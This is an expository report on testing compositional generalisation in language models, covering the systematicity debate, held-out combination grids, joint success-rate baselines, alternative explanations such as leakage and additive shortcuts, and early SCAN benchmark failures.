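# Testing whether a language model's internal representations are reusable by combining conditions

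## What compositional generalisation is and what a reusable representation would be

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of things learned separately. Suppose a developer trains a language model to write French prose when instructed to answer in French, and English verse when instructed to answer in verse, but never gives it both instructions together. A user then asks for French verse and gets it. Perhaps the model learned one internal state that represents "French" and another that represents "verse", and each had its usual effect on the output when the two occurred together. Other explanations are possible, and we cannot tell which is right from the poem alone.

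A *condition* is a feature of the input or instruction that calls for a particular behaviour, such as "answer in French". A *primitive* is any unit that can be combined with others, such as a word, a rule, a skill or a condition. A *combination* is an input in which two or more primitives occur together, and a *held-out combination* is one that the experimenter excluded from training, although the training data included each of its parts. Compositional generalisation is correct behaviour on new combinations of primitives that appeared separately in training. Li (2022), in *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization*, gives a minimal example in which a model trained on blue rectangles and green triangles correctly identifies a blue triangle. Blue triangles had zero probability in the training data, whereas in the usual machine learning test, training and test examples come from the same distribution.

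In linguistics, the principle of compositionality is that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) points out that this principle alone excludes nothing, because a system that treats every whole sentence as a single part with its own meaning also satisfies it. The claim that a model is compositional therefore has content only if we specify the parts and how they combine. Here the parts are a language and a literary form, but another experimenter might reasonably split "verse" into metre, rhyme and line breaks, and might get a different result.

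### Systematicity and productivity

Hupkes and colleagues separate two abilities that often go by the same name. *Systematicity* is the ability to recombine known parts and rules. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". They test it by combining two words that never share a context in training but would be plausible together given the rest of the data. *Productivity* is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in the model's training data.

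The request for French verse tests systematicity. The nearest thing to a productivity test would be a request with six conditions put to a model that had never met more than two at once. A model might fail that second test because long instructions are hard for it, even if it has no trouble with new pairings, so a single score over both kinds of case would be difficult to read. (Usage varies. Li notes that many researchers use "systematic" and "compositional" generalisation for the same thing.)

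Systematicity also varies in strength. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic learner can process familiar words in new combinations as long as each word is in a syntactic position it has already occupied in training. For example, after training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John". A strongly systematic learner can also process words in positions they never held in training, including positions in embedded clauses. Most tests that combine instructions resemble tests of weak systematicity, because a phrase such as "in French" appears in much the same position in the new request as in familiar ones.

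### The argument from systematicity

The term comes from a dispute about human minds. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They contrasted this with learning a language by memorising an enormous phrase book, where a learner can know one page and nothing of the rest. They explained the difference by arguing that the thoughts these two sentences express have the same constituents in different arrangements, so a mind that can think one can also think the other.

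Besides shared constituents, Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument needs the premise that each word makes approximately the same contribution to every expression in which it occurs. Idioms are exceptions. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean does not help a reader work out that "the man kicked the bucket" can mean that he died.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were criticising connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units joined by weighted links, from which present language models descend. The architecture allows a network to have a node for "John loves the girl" but none for "the girl loves John". Breaking the thought into features does not necessarily help. If the features are "John as the one who loves" and "the girl as the one loved", and each is atomic, then "John as the one loved" is an unrelated feature that the network may or may not have. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept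 that an engineer could build a network with both nodes, and that a network could implement a symbol system. They object that connectionism supplies no mechanism to make minds systematic, and so does not explain why all minds are.

Two replies became common, according to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*. One is that specialised networks can be more systematic than the argument allows, and the other is that people can be less systematic than it assumes. A third reply is that symbolic systems do not guarantee systematicity either, because having parts does not guarantee that a system can recombine them freely. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates this reply, which comes from the philosopher Ken Aizawa. In his example, a Turing machine, an idealised computer, operates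 on the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. It may be able to represent that John loves Mary and still be unable to represent that Mary loves John. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, concede that someone can contrive a symbolic system with such gaps, but answer that the gaps require extra rules, whereas symbolic systems are systematic by default.

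This dispute over guarantees matters less for an experimenter studying a particular trained model. Fodor and Pylyshyn ask what an architecture makes inevitable, whereas the experimenter asks whether this network has shared parts and uses them. Training may produce such parts even if the architecture doesn't guarantee them.

### Behaviour and representation

A model shows *compositional behaviour* if its outputs are right on new combinations of primitives. It has *compositional representations* if its internal states have parts that stand for those primitives. Much of the disagreement about neural networks comes from failing to distinguish the two. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks match people on compositionality when both are judged by the same empirical standards, which is mostly a claim about behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that the 1988 challenge remains unmet,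 partly because even when a network behaves well, its behaviour comes without an explanation.

Goodale and Mascarenhas use a thought experiment to distinguish systematic behaviour from compositional representation. They consider a language with exactly four sentences, written in logical notation as aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store it is as a list of four unanalysed items. A speaker with that list handles every sentence correctly, so the behaviour is perfectly systematic, but nothing in the speaker's head stands for a, b or R.

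Experimenters hold combinations out of training because a list copied from the training data would have no entry for them. Success on a held-out combination therefore rules out a copied list, but it doesn't show which parts and rules the model used. As Hupkes and colleagues observe, any model that gets a new sequence right must have built its output from some parts by some rule, but these may not be the ones the experimenter had in mind. The model that produced French verse might have treated the request as similar to a familiar one, such as a request for the words of a French song, and relied on that similarity to answer. In that case, it may have no state for "verse" that it also uses when writing English poems.

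*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) describes compositional representations as "necessary but not sufficient" for compositional behaviour. Vegner and colleagues are more cautious. They attribute the claim of necessity to Fodor and Pylyshyn and their allies, and remark that a model that behaved systematically without such representations would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge. Their caution seems right, because if necessity is a theoretical commitment, using it to infer compositional representations from compositional behaviour assumes the point at issue.

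Failure is also unreliable evidence about a model's representations. A model may represent each condition properly and still give a wrong answer because a later, unsystematic component interferes. Vegner and colleagues compare this to a child who knows that a hidden toy still exists but is too distracted to reach for it. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, have fallen short on several benchmarks of compositional behaviour, but we can't tell from the scores alone which stage went wrong.

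### Three requirements for reuse

A *reusable representation* is an internal state that stands for one primitive and has the same effect in every combination that includes the primitive. This definition has three requirements, and a model can meet some of them without meeting the others.

1. **It is present whenever the primitive is.** If a request calls for French, the state for "French" occurs, whether the answer is to be prose, verse or a shopping list. A model with one state for "French prose" and an unrelated one for "French verse" fails here, in the same way as the network with separate features for John the lover and John the beloved.
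2. **It has the same form across combinations.** Someone who has learned to recognise the state in requests for prose could recognise it in requests for verse without learning anything new. Exact identity would be too much to demand. Paul Smolensky, a connectionist critic of Fodor and Pylyshyn, expected a network to represent coffee differently in "can with coffee" and "tree with coffee", with a family resemblance between the two. They replied that a resemblance is no use until someone says how close it must be for inferences to go through. In a network the states are lists of numbers, so their similarity is at least measurable, but the measurement does not supply the threshold.
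3. **Later computation uses it in the same way.** A state can be present and constant while the rest of the network ignores it. It can also drive the answer in prose and lie idle in verse, where some other route does the work.

A model can use a state in the same way and produce different surface results. Traditional French verse counts syllables, while traditional English verse also regulates stress, so a model that applied English metre to French would write bad French poems. Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest that the word "good" keeps one meaning in "a good book", which is good to read, and "a good rest", which leaves one refreshed, with the noun determining which interest is relevant. "Verse" could work similarly, as an instruction to use the metre customary in the language of the poem.

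French verse is also an easier case than "John loves Mary". It resembles another of their examples, "brown cow". Something is a brown cow if and only if it is brown and it is a cow. Likewise, an answer is French verse if it is French and it is verse, and the order of the two conditions hardly matters. "John loves Mary" also requires some record of who loves whom. A model could have fully reusable states for its conditions without a reliable way to keep such a record, so evidence about one should not count as evidence about the other.

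A model that reuses its states can represent every combination of ten languages and ten literary forms with twenty states instead of a hundred. Similarly, Vegner and colleagues expect the amount of training data needed to grow in proportion to the number of concepts for a systematic learner, but exponentially for an unsystematic one.

### Looking inside a transformer

Researchers check the three requirements by examining and altering the network's internal states. A few technical terms are enough to follow their methods.

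A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers). It then revises these vectors in a series of steps called *layers*. Within a layer, *attention* lets the vector at one position draw in information from other positions, with weights that depend on what the vectors contain. For example, the vector for a word after "in French, please" can carry the information that the answer should be in French. Griffiths and colleagues regard attention as the feature that lets transformers recombine what they have learned as they process text. After attention, a small network in the layer processes each position separately. In this report, an *activation* is the vector the transformer computes at a given layer and token position.

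A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one for French, a researcher collects activations from many requests, some calling for French and some not, and fits weights so that the weighted sum of an activation's numbers is high for French and low otherwise. If the probe also works on new requests, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not rely on it. Vegner and colleagues cite evidence that probes can recover properties that are irrelevant to the task.

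Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by intervening on its activations. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two inputs, say a request for French prose and the same request for English prose, copy an activation from the French run into the corresponding place in the English run, and let the run continue. If the answer switches to French, the later layers use something in the copied vector. But the vector also carries whatever else the network had computed at that position, so a successful patch isolates "French" only if the two inputs match in every other respect.

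A *steering vector* is a narrower idea: a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One common way to make one is to average the activations over requests for French and subtract the average over matching requests for English. The researcher then scales the difference by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations during an unrelated request. If a vector derived from prose also made the model write verse in French instead of English, that would be fairly direct evidence that later layers use the state in the same way in both settings. However, a large enough strength can force the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

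## How a combined-condition test is built and what its results can show

An experimenter testing whether a model can write French verse without training on any has to control which combinations of language and style it trains on. The usual design is a grid. For example, four output languages and three styles give twelve cells. We fine-tune a language model (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on requests from eight of the cells and keep the other four for testing.

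| | Prose | Verse | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | train | train | test |
| French | train | test | train |
| German | test | train | train |
| Spanish | train | test | train |

Every language appears in two training cells. Prose and dialogue appear in three each, and verse in two. If we had held out the whole French row, a failure on French verse might only mean that the model had never learned to answer in French. Of the 495 ways to hold out four of the twelve cells, 39 remove an entire language or style, which leaves 456 usable designs.

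Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the requirement formally. Write C for the set of combinations, P for the set of primitives and R for the set of rules that combine them. Then:

C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, P_test ⊆ P_train, R_test ⊆ R_train

The first two conditions define a held-out combination as a new combination of parts that each appear in training. The third, that every rule in the test also occurs in training, is easy to miss. In our grid, the rule is to satisfy two instructions in one answer, and all eight training cells require it. If we had trained the model only on single instructions, with "answer in French" on some requests and "answer in verse" on others, the test would introduce both a new pair and the new task of following two instructions at once, and a failure could come from either.

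The choice among usable designs affects the score. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, compared three policies for choosing training combinations from collections of reviews labeled for attributes such as sentiment and topic. The easiest policy removes one combination at a time and averages the results over every choice. The middle one trains on half the combinations, chosen so that the pairs of attributes in training differ as much as possible from those in the test. The hardest keeps as few training combinations as possible while still including every attribute, which in our grid would mean four cells. One method they tested was CTRL, a language model that reads codes for the desired attributes. Its accuracy on training combinations stayed at about 78% or 79% under all three policies,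 but its accuracy on new combinations fell from 75% with one combination missing to 70% with half missing and 66% with the fewest in training. CTRL is old now, but a score on new combinations is still hard to interpret unless we know how many combinations the model trained on.

*PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) describes a harsher test, in which models learned to write text on a requested topic and at a requested length, but the training data for one topic, such as sports, included no length instructions. When asked for texts of a given length on that topic, PrefixLM-NL lost little accuracy, while FUDGE-NL lost a great deal and wrote poor text. Both models had the same gap in their training data, so the gap alone does not explain the difference in their results.

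### What joint success to expect

Suppose the model answers in French on 90% of requests that ask only for French, and writes acceptable verse on 80% of requests that ask only for verse. How often should we expect French verse when we ask for both?

If success on one condition does not depend on success on the other, the expected joint rate is the product, 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. This is the *independence baseline*. But the two kinds of success may well depend on each other, so it helps to know how far the joint rate could move for that reason alone. Take 100 requests for French verse and assume that neither rate changes. Ten answers fail on language and twenty fail on verse. If no answer fails on both, thirty answers fail altogether and 70 succeed. If all ten language failures are also verse failures, only twenty answers fail and 80 succeed. The joint rate must therefore lie between 0.70 and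 0.80. In general, for separate rates *a* and *b*:

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

Now suppose we observe a joint rate of 0.35. The original rates can't produce this however the failures overlap, so at least one behaviour got worse when we asked for both. With a joint rate of 0.35, the two rates measured within the combined answers can add up to at most 1.35. They added up to 1.70 before, so their sum fell by at least 0.35.

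We score each condition separately in the combined answers to see which one the model fails to meet. Suppose the joint rate is 0.35, meaning that 35% of the answers are both in French and in verse. If 88% of the answers are in French and only 38% are in verse, the model usually kept the language but often dropped the style. If instead 66% are in French and 66% are in verse, then 62% of the answers satisfy exactly one condition, and the two instructions seem to compete. These results need different explanations, even though the joint rate is the same.

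Published papers often report the separate rates without the joint one. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) concerns dialogue systems that must express a requested emotion and perform a requested act, such as asking a question. CTRL's accuracy on emotion was 71.27% for attribute combinations in its training data and 67.34% for new ones. Its accuracy on acts fell further, from 43.15% to 33.50%. We can't tell from these figures how many replies had both attributes right. The accuracy that Zhong and colleagues report has a similar limit because it is an average over the conditions. In our example, that average would be 0.85 whether the joint rate was 0.70 or 0.80.

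The baseline of 0.72 can be too low when requests vary in difficulty. Suppose the model always meets both conditions on the easy half of the requests, but on the hard half it succeeds on French 80% of the time and on verse 60% of the time. The overall rates are still 0.90 and 0.80. If the two successes are independent within each half, the joint rate is 0.74, because the failures on both conditions occur in the hard half. Where possible, the experimenter should multiply the two success rates for each request, or each kind of request, and then average the products.

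Because of sampling error, a true rate of 0.72 will typically produce observed rates between 0.63 and 0.81 in a test of 100 requests. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.72 from 0.35, but not from 0.70 or 0.80. More requests for French verse would narrow the range for that combination, but would provide little evidence about German prose.

A more direct comparison is between held-out pairs and pairs from the training cells. If the model produces English verse, a pair it trained on, only 35% of the time, then a 35% rate on French verse, a held-out pair, is no evidence of trouble with new combinations, because the model is bad at following two instructions even when it has trained on the pair. If it succeeds 72% of the time on training pairs and 35% on held-out ones, the novelty of the pair probably matters. Researchers can use the same arithmetic to judge how well models follow several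 real instructions at once.

### Why a rate of 0.72 does not establish reuse

Suppose the model reaches 0.72 on French verse. Even if this score suggests that the two behaviours are statistically independent, it does not show that the model has a separate state for each and uses both. Statistical independence concerns only which requests succeed. A model with one state for "French prose" and an unrelated state for "French verse" could succeed on the same share of requests. A model that does reuse its states could score above or below 0.72, for example if one faulty later layer spoils both the language and the style of the same answers.

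There are at least three other ways to reach a good score on held-out cells.

#### The model had already seen the combination

*Leakage* is the presence of supposedly unseen combinations in a model's training data. Our grid keeps French verse out of the fine-tuning data, but the model was pretrained on an enormous amount of text that almost certainly included French poems. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, argue that leakage undermines any test that relies on dividing data into training and test combinations. A held-out combination is new to a model trained only on the experimenter's data, but nobody can normally guarantee this for a model with a large pretraining corpus, and the problem grows with the corpus.

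They also object that such tests measure only outputs and so reveal little about what the model understood. Instead, they show the model every example in a small dataset and ask for a program that generates the dataset. In their task, a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 grid of symbols, with each letter controlling four squares. Each letter has two possible values, so there are sixteen strings. A program that treats the letters separately can be short, but one that doesn't use this structure has to list all sixteen cases. They score each program from 0 to 100 by how compactly it captures the mapping, with a penalty for each string it gets wrong.

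An ordinary test, with eight examples in the prompt and a new string to complete, served as a comparison. Models that did well on one test did not reliably do well on the other. When each letter controlled one row of the grid, Qwen-Max completed every new string correctly but scored only 46.67 for its programs, which were nearly as compact as possible but wrong on about half of the sixteen strings. When each letter controlled a 2 × 2 block, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 86.67% of new strings correctly but scored 1.90 for its programs.

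I would not conclude from this that the correct completions were flukes. People can use their language's grammar without being able to state it, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that stating rules and producing results may be different processes in a language model. The programs are also outputs, so they do not show which internal states the model used when it completed the grids. The leakage objection is stronger and applies directly to French verse.

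The best remedy is to use primitives that cannot have appeared together in the model's training data. We could invent a style, for example one where every third sentence names a colour, or train a small model from scratch on an artificial language. If we have access to the pretraining data, we could search it for the combination, but a search can miss cases such as an unlabelled French poem quoted inside an English essay.

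#### Each condition adds its own contribution to the output

Even in a grid without leakage, the model might get the new cells right by adding the separate effects of the two conditions. A transformer chooses its next token by computing a score for every token in its vocabulary. "French" might raise the scores of French words, and "verse" might raise the scores of line breaks and words common in poems. The sum would then favour French words in short lines, even though the model had computed nothing specific to French verse.

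In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) work out what kernel models can do. These models have fixed internal features and learn only how much weight to give each feature in the output. The inputs have discrete parts, such as a colour and a shape, and two inputs are more similar the more parts they share. Lippl and Stachenfeld regard this as the best case for compositional generalisation, because the parts are distinct in the representation from the start.

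They prove that the output of such a model is always a sum of values, one for each part or combination of parts that occurred in training. For an input with two parts *z*₁ and *z*₂ that appeared together in training, the output is:

*f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) + *f*₁₂(*z*₁, *z*₂)

The term *f*₁₂ lets the model fit any training data because it can store a separate correction for each pair. But for a pair not in the training data, there is no correction, so the output reduces to *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂).

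A sum over the parts is enough for some tasks, such as those where each part has a hidden number and the answer is their total. It is also enough for AND and OR, because a threshold on the sum can separate the cases. A sum can handle an ordering too. A model that has learned from A > B and B > C can give each item a rank and judge A against C by the difference between their ranks.

Adding one value for each part is not enough for multiplication, or for "exclusive or" (XOR), where the answer is yes if exactly one of the two parts is true. Suppose a positive output means yes and a negative one means no. For XOR, the outputs for true–false and false–true must both be positive, so their total is positive, while the outputs for true–true and false–false must both be negative, so their total is negative. But if every output is a sum of one value for each part, both totals contain the same four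 values and must be equal. For the same reason, a model that only adds such values cannot infer equivalence, for example that A and C belong to the same class because A matches B and B matches C.

When an input has three parts, the model can also use pairs of parts that appeared together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld give it a context cue and two features, where the cue determines which feature decides the answer. The model can handle a new pair of features because it has learned a value for each feature combined with each cue. But if two cues mean the same thing and some features appeared with only one of them in training, a learner that treated the cues as synonyms could apply what it learned with one cue to the other. The model fails here because it only adds up learned values, and it has none for the new combination of cue and feature.

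French verse is on the easy side of this divide, at least if we score it crudely. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) contains a related proof for models that compute a score by adding terms for separate attributes. These models extrapolate to any new combination within what the paper calls the discrete affine hull of the training combinations, which roughly means any combination that we can reach by adding and subtracting training cells. In our grid:

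French verse = French prose + English verse − English prose

All three cells on the right are in the training data, and similar sums give Spanish verse, German prose and English dialogue. A model that only added could therefore fill in our whole test set. Training on only four cells would not have fixed the sums, because four cells do not connect all four languages and three styles. So a more severe split also makes the additive shortcut harder to learn.

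I think such a model does reuse something, since "French" makes the same contribution everywhere, but it has no later computation that takes both conditions into account. It therefore cannot use the combination of French and verse to determine that it should count syllables by the French rule. An experimenter who scores only the language and the line breaks will miss this limitation, but might detect it by also scoring the metre.

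Addition can also work badly. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that standard training tends to spread weight across all available terms, so that a model puts part of what it learns into *f*₁₂ even when the parts alone would do. On new pairs that part goes missing. They call this a *memorisation leak*, which is a different thing from leakage of test data. For their addition task, the model's answer on a new pair is the correct total multiplied by:

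*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*)

Here *p* is the number of values the model saw with every partner in training. *S* measures how strongly the representation encodes each part by itself, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the representation encodes no pairs. With *S* = 0.4 and *p* = 1, *m* is about 0.67, so the model answers 4 where the correct total is 6. With the same *S* and *p* = 4, *m* is about 0.89. Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained image networks on pairs of pictures. These networks gave shrunken answers on new pairs too, but the shrinkage was generally smaller with more training combinations.

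They also found that the choice of held-out cells can cause *shortcut bias*. In the hardest version of their context task, they removed every case where the first feature pointed to category 2 and the second to category 1. In the remaining data, the context cue alone predicted the right category two thirds of the time, but in the removed cases it always predicted the wrong one. The image networks scored below chance on the removed cases, as expected if they relied on the cue. Our grid has a milder version of this problem. We held out verse in French and Spanish, so the model trains on verse only in English and German, and it may learn to avoid Romance languages when it writes poems. We can reduce the risk by repeating the experiment several times with different cells held out.

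It's unclear how far these results carry over to language models. The proof covers kernel models, and the experiments used small networks and image networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that small networks which changed their internal features during training could learn the equivalence task that a kernel model fails. So a sum is a serious alternative explanation for success on simple pairs, but a transformer may be able to compute more than a sum.

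#### The model swaps one familiar fragment for another

Suppose a model learns that "in verse" and "as a poem" always lead to the same kind of answer. If it has trained on "in French, as a poem", it can answer "in French, in verse" by treating the new request as the old one. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes exactly which new requests a model can handle this way.

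Their definition has three steps.

1. Two fragments count as interchangeable if they gave the same output in at least *k* shared contexts in the training data, and never gave different outputs in a shared context.
2. Two inputs are neighbours if they differ only by interchangeable fragments.
3. The *coverage* of the training data is the set of all inputs that we can reach from some training input by moving from neighbour to neighbour.

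The coverage principle is that if a learner generalises only by such substitutions, the training data do not constrain its answers outside the coverage. This is close to being true by definition, so a correct answer outside the coverage would show that the learner had some other method, not that the principle was false. Chang and colleagues suggest two such methods. A learner could exploit a general property of a function (for example, that the order of its arguments makes no difference), or it could reuse one operation at several points in a computation.

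*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025), a revised and retitled paper, trains small GPT-2 models from scratch on arbitrary lookup tables. One table turns two tokens into an intermediate value, and a second table turns this value and a third token into the answer. Because the tables are random, the models cannot have seen them before, and there are no general properties to exploit.

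With 50 possible tokens, accuracy outside the coverage stayed at the chance level of 1 in 50 throughout training, because each of those test inputs needed a random table entry that never occurred in the training data. With 5,000 training examples, every test combination made of known entries was already inside the coverage by the weakest standard, *k* = 1. But even with 10,000 examples, combinations that met only this standard improved slowly over long training, while those with more shared contexts improved much faster. A model seems to need training data in which two fragments agree several times before it reliably treats them as the same.

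Substitution therefore requires a lot of training data. The number of examples a model needed for near-perfect accuracy on new combinations grew roughly as the number of tokens to the power 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens required nearly five times as many examples. The exponent was the same for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Applying the definition to our grid takes some interpretation, because it concerns inputs of fixed length and a single output token. French and English never yield the same text, but they may yield the same layout decisions, such as where to break a line. French shares one training style with English, prose, and one with German, dialogue. The model could therefore lay out French verse as it does English verse or German verse, but only one shared context supports each swap. French and Spanish share two training styles, but Spanish verse is also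 a test cell, so the model has no training examples of its layout to reuse.

Substitution is compatible with a reusable representation and may even produce one. Chang and colleagues found that when a model succeeded on their two-table task, inputs with the same intermediate value had similar activations, and interventions on those activations confirmed that the answer depended on them. But they also found that a model could succeed without such a state in a version of the task where the second token affects the answer both through the intermediate value and directly. After extremely long training on nearly all the possible combinations, a model reached 96% accuracy on new ones. Its activations grouped by the intermediate value together with the second token, rather than by the intermediate value alone, as if the model had one state for "verse after French" and another for "verse after English".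 Accuracy alone would not have revealed that the model lacked a shared state.

### Failures with ordinary causes

A low score on held-out cells is just as easy to overinterpret. We should check whether the combination was a fair test before attributing the score to the model's representations.

One of the primitives may be weak, and an average can hide this. A rate of 0.90 for "answers in the requested language" could be the average of 0.99 for English, 0.95 for French, 0.95 for Spanish and 0.71 for German. The joint rate for German prose can then hardly exceed 0.71, however well the model combines its skills, so the right baseline uses the German rate. Sometimes the weak skill is one we did not list. For example, French verse needs some knowledge of French syllables, which neither French prose nor English verse tests.

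The combination may also be contradictory or ambiguous. No answer can be both a single sentence and three paragraphs long. Other combinations are possible but ambiguous. For example, two careful readers could disagree about whether an unrhymed French poem with irregular lines counts as verse. If they disagree on a fifth of the answers in a test cell, a small shortfall in that cell means little. It's worth having people attempt some of the combinations and score each other's work before testing a model.

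A model may also fail because its capacity is limited. A small model may follow either instruction alone but not both together, or it may fail when the request is long. We can test this by adding a second instruction that requires nothing new, or by repeating the experiment with a larger model. In the experiments on lookup tables, even the model with 1.5 billion parameters did not do significantly better when one token affected the answer by two routes, which suggests that size was not the obstacle there.

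We can check all of these by training a second model, identical to the first except that it trains on all twelve cells. If it reaches 0.72 on French verse and the original model reaches 0.35, then French verse is feasible for a model of this kind and our scoring can detect it. The missing training cells must then account for most of the difference. If the second model also reaches only 0.35, we learn very little about generalisation from the test.

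### Combinations that separate the explanations

Success on held-out pairs is compatible with all the explanations above, but they come apart on other combinations.

The test can also use *triples* of conditions. Adding a third condition, formal or informal address, doubles the grid to 24 cells. We can then hold out informal French verse while training on formal French verse, informal French prose and informal English verse, so that training includes every pair within the triple but not the triple itself. Leaked copies should be rarer, because fewer texts fit three descriptions than two. A summing model can use everything it learned about the pairs, so it should fail only where the right answer depends on all three conditions together. If the third condition alone succeeds 90% of the time, the independence baseline falls to 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 0.65, so a moderate drop from pairs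 to triples would not be surprising under any explanation.

The result of an *order-sensitive combination* depends on which operation comes first. Reversing the list 1, 2, 3 and then deleting the first item gives 2, 1, but deleting the first item and then reversing gives 3, 2. A model that adds a contribution for "reverse" to one for "delete" gives the same answer to both requests. It could do a little better with separate values for an instruction in first and second place, as in Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models of rankings. But the second operation has to act on the result of the first, and a sum has no step where that could happen. A model with reusable states for "reverse" and "delete" also needs a record of their order, just as it needs word order to tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", so failure here is weak evidence against reuse.

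A *primitive learned in one context only* is perhaps the most revealing case. Suppose a model trains on English prose, English verse and French prose, and is then asked for French verse. Lippl and Stachenfeld analyse a task with this structure. Two of the three training cells are in English, including the only one with verse, so "verse" becomes a partial cue for English. In their model, the evidence for the right answer is weaker on the new cell than on the training cells, but still present. With *S* = 0.4, it is about 0.47 times as strong. A model that relies on substitution has the least possible support here, because French and English share only one training context, prose.

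A model with a reusable state for French should by definition do well on this test, but training in a single context may not produce such a state. If the fine-tuning data contains French only as prose, it doesn't distinguish "French" from "French prose". Failure would suggest that the model never formed the general state. If we have dealt with leakage, success would be hard to explain without such a state.

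The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone applies. More than one may apply in a real model, and the memorisation leak is itself a mixture of memory and addition.

| Explanation | Held-out pairs | Held-out triples | Order-sensitive combinations | Primitive learned in one context only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Success only on pairs that leaked into training | Success only on leaked triples, which are rarer | Success only in the order that occurred in training | Failure outside that context, unless the combination leaked |
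| Summed contributions | Success where adding gives the right answer, possibly in weakened form; failure on tasks like XOR | Success where single conditions and trained pairs determine the answer | The same answer for both orders, or at best success on simple rankings | The right tendency, but weaker, with a pull towards the trained context |
| Fragment substitution | Success inside the coverage, more reliable with more shared contexts | Success only if a chain of swaps leads back to a training example | Each order needs its own supporting examples | Slow or unreliable, with one shared context at most |
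| Reusable representation | Close to the rate on trained pairs | Close to the rate on trained triples, if capacity allows | Success only if the model also keeps track of order | Success, if training in one context produced a general state |

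## Failures on compositional benchmarks, from SCAN to the present

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers released SCAN, PCFG SET, CFQ and COGS, four benchmarks that keep certain combinations out of the training data. A program generates every example in each benchmark from explicit rules, so the experimenters know exactly which combinations a model has trained on. They trained their first models from scratch on only these examples, so leakage from a pretraining corpus could not explain a success. These models rarely succeeded on the held-out combinations. Some of the failures were later found to result from how the experimenters trained the models, but others have been harder to remove.

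### A new verb, a new phrase and longer sequences in SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, in which a model translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Opposite" means turning twice before the action, and "around" means turning four times with the action after each turn, so "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands.

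Lake and Baroni tested only recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and update a running summary. Their best network overall was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, it got 99.7% of the test commands exactly right.

Two other SCAN splits withhold commands more systematically. In the "jump" split, the training data include "jump" only as a one-word command, along with every command that uses "walk", "run" or "look". The test consists of commands such as "jump twice". The LSTM got 0.08% of these right, and the best of 180 network designs got 1.2%. In the length split, training commands need at most 22 actions and test commands need between 24 and 48. The LSTM scored 13.8%, and the best design scored 20.8%.

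Anyone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" should understand "jump twice", but the network had no evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as running, so the "jump" result is less damning than it looks. When Lake and Baroni added eight longer commands containing "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. When they isolated "turn left" instead of "jump", the LSTM scored 90.0%, probably because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left". Even so, the network could handle "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", which would be a strange mistake for a model with a reusable representation of "turn left".

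Lake and Baroni also compared the network's internal states using the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The states closest to "run" were those for "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65). The closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. So the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, which would explain why it did not apply "twice" to "jump". They did not test this explanation by altering the states.

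Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, suspected that the "jump" split mostly tests how quickly a network learns a new word, so they withheld a combination of two words that were each common in the training data. The training data included commands like "walk around left" and "walk right", but never a verb followed by "around right". An LSTM got 2.46% of the withheld commands correct. When they withheld only "jump around right" and kept "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right", it scored 98.43%. Including just one of those three phrases in the training data was enough for almost perfect results.

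The network seems to have learned "around right" as a single pattern with a slot for the verb, and to have been unable to build it from "around" and "right". Accuracy was also just 23.49% when the training data omitted shorter phrases such as "walk right" and "run right", so length was not the only difficulty. An experimenter who had withheld only "jump around right" would have seen a score near 100% and might have concluded that the network had separate, reusable states for all three words.

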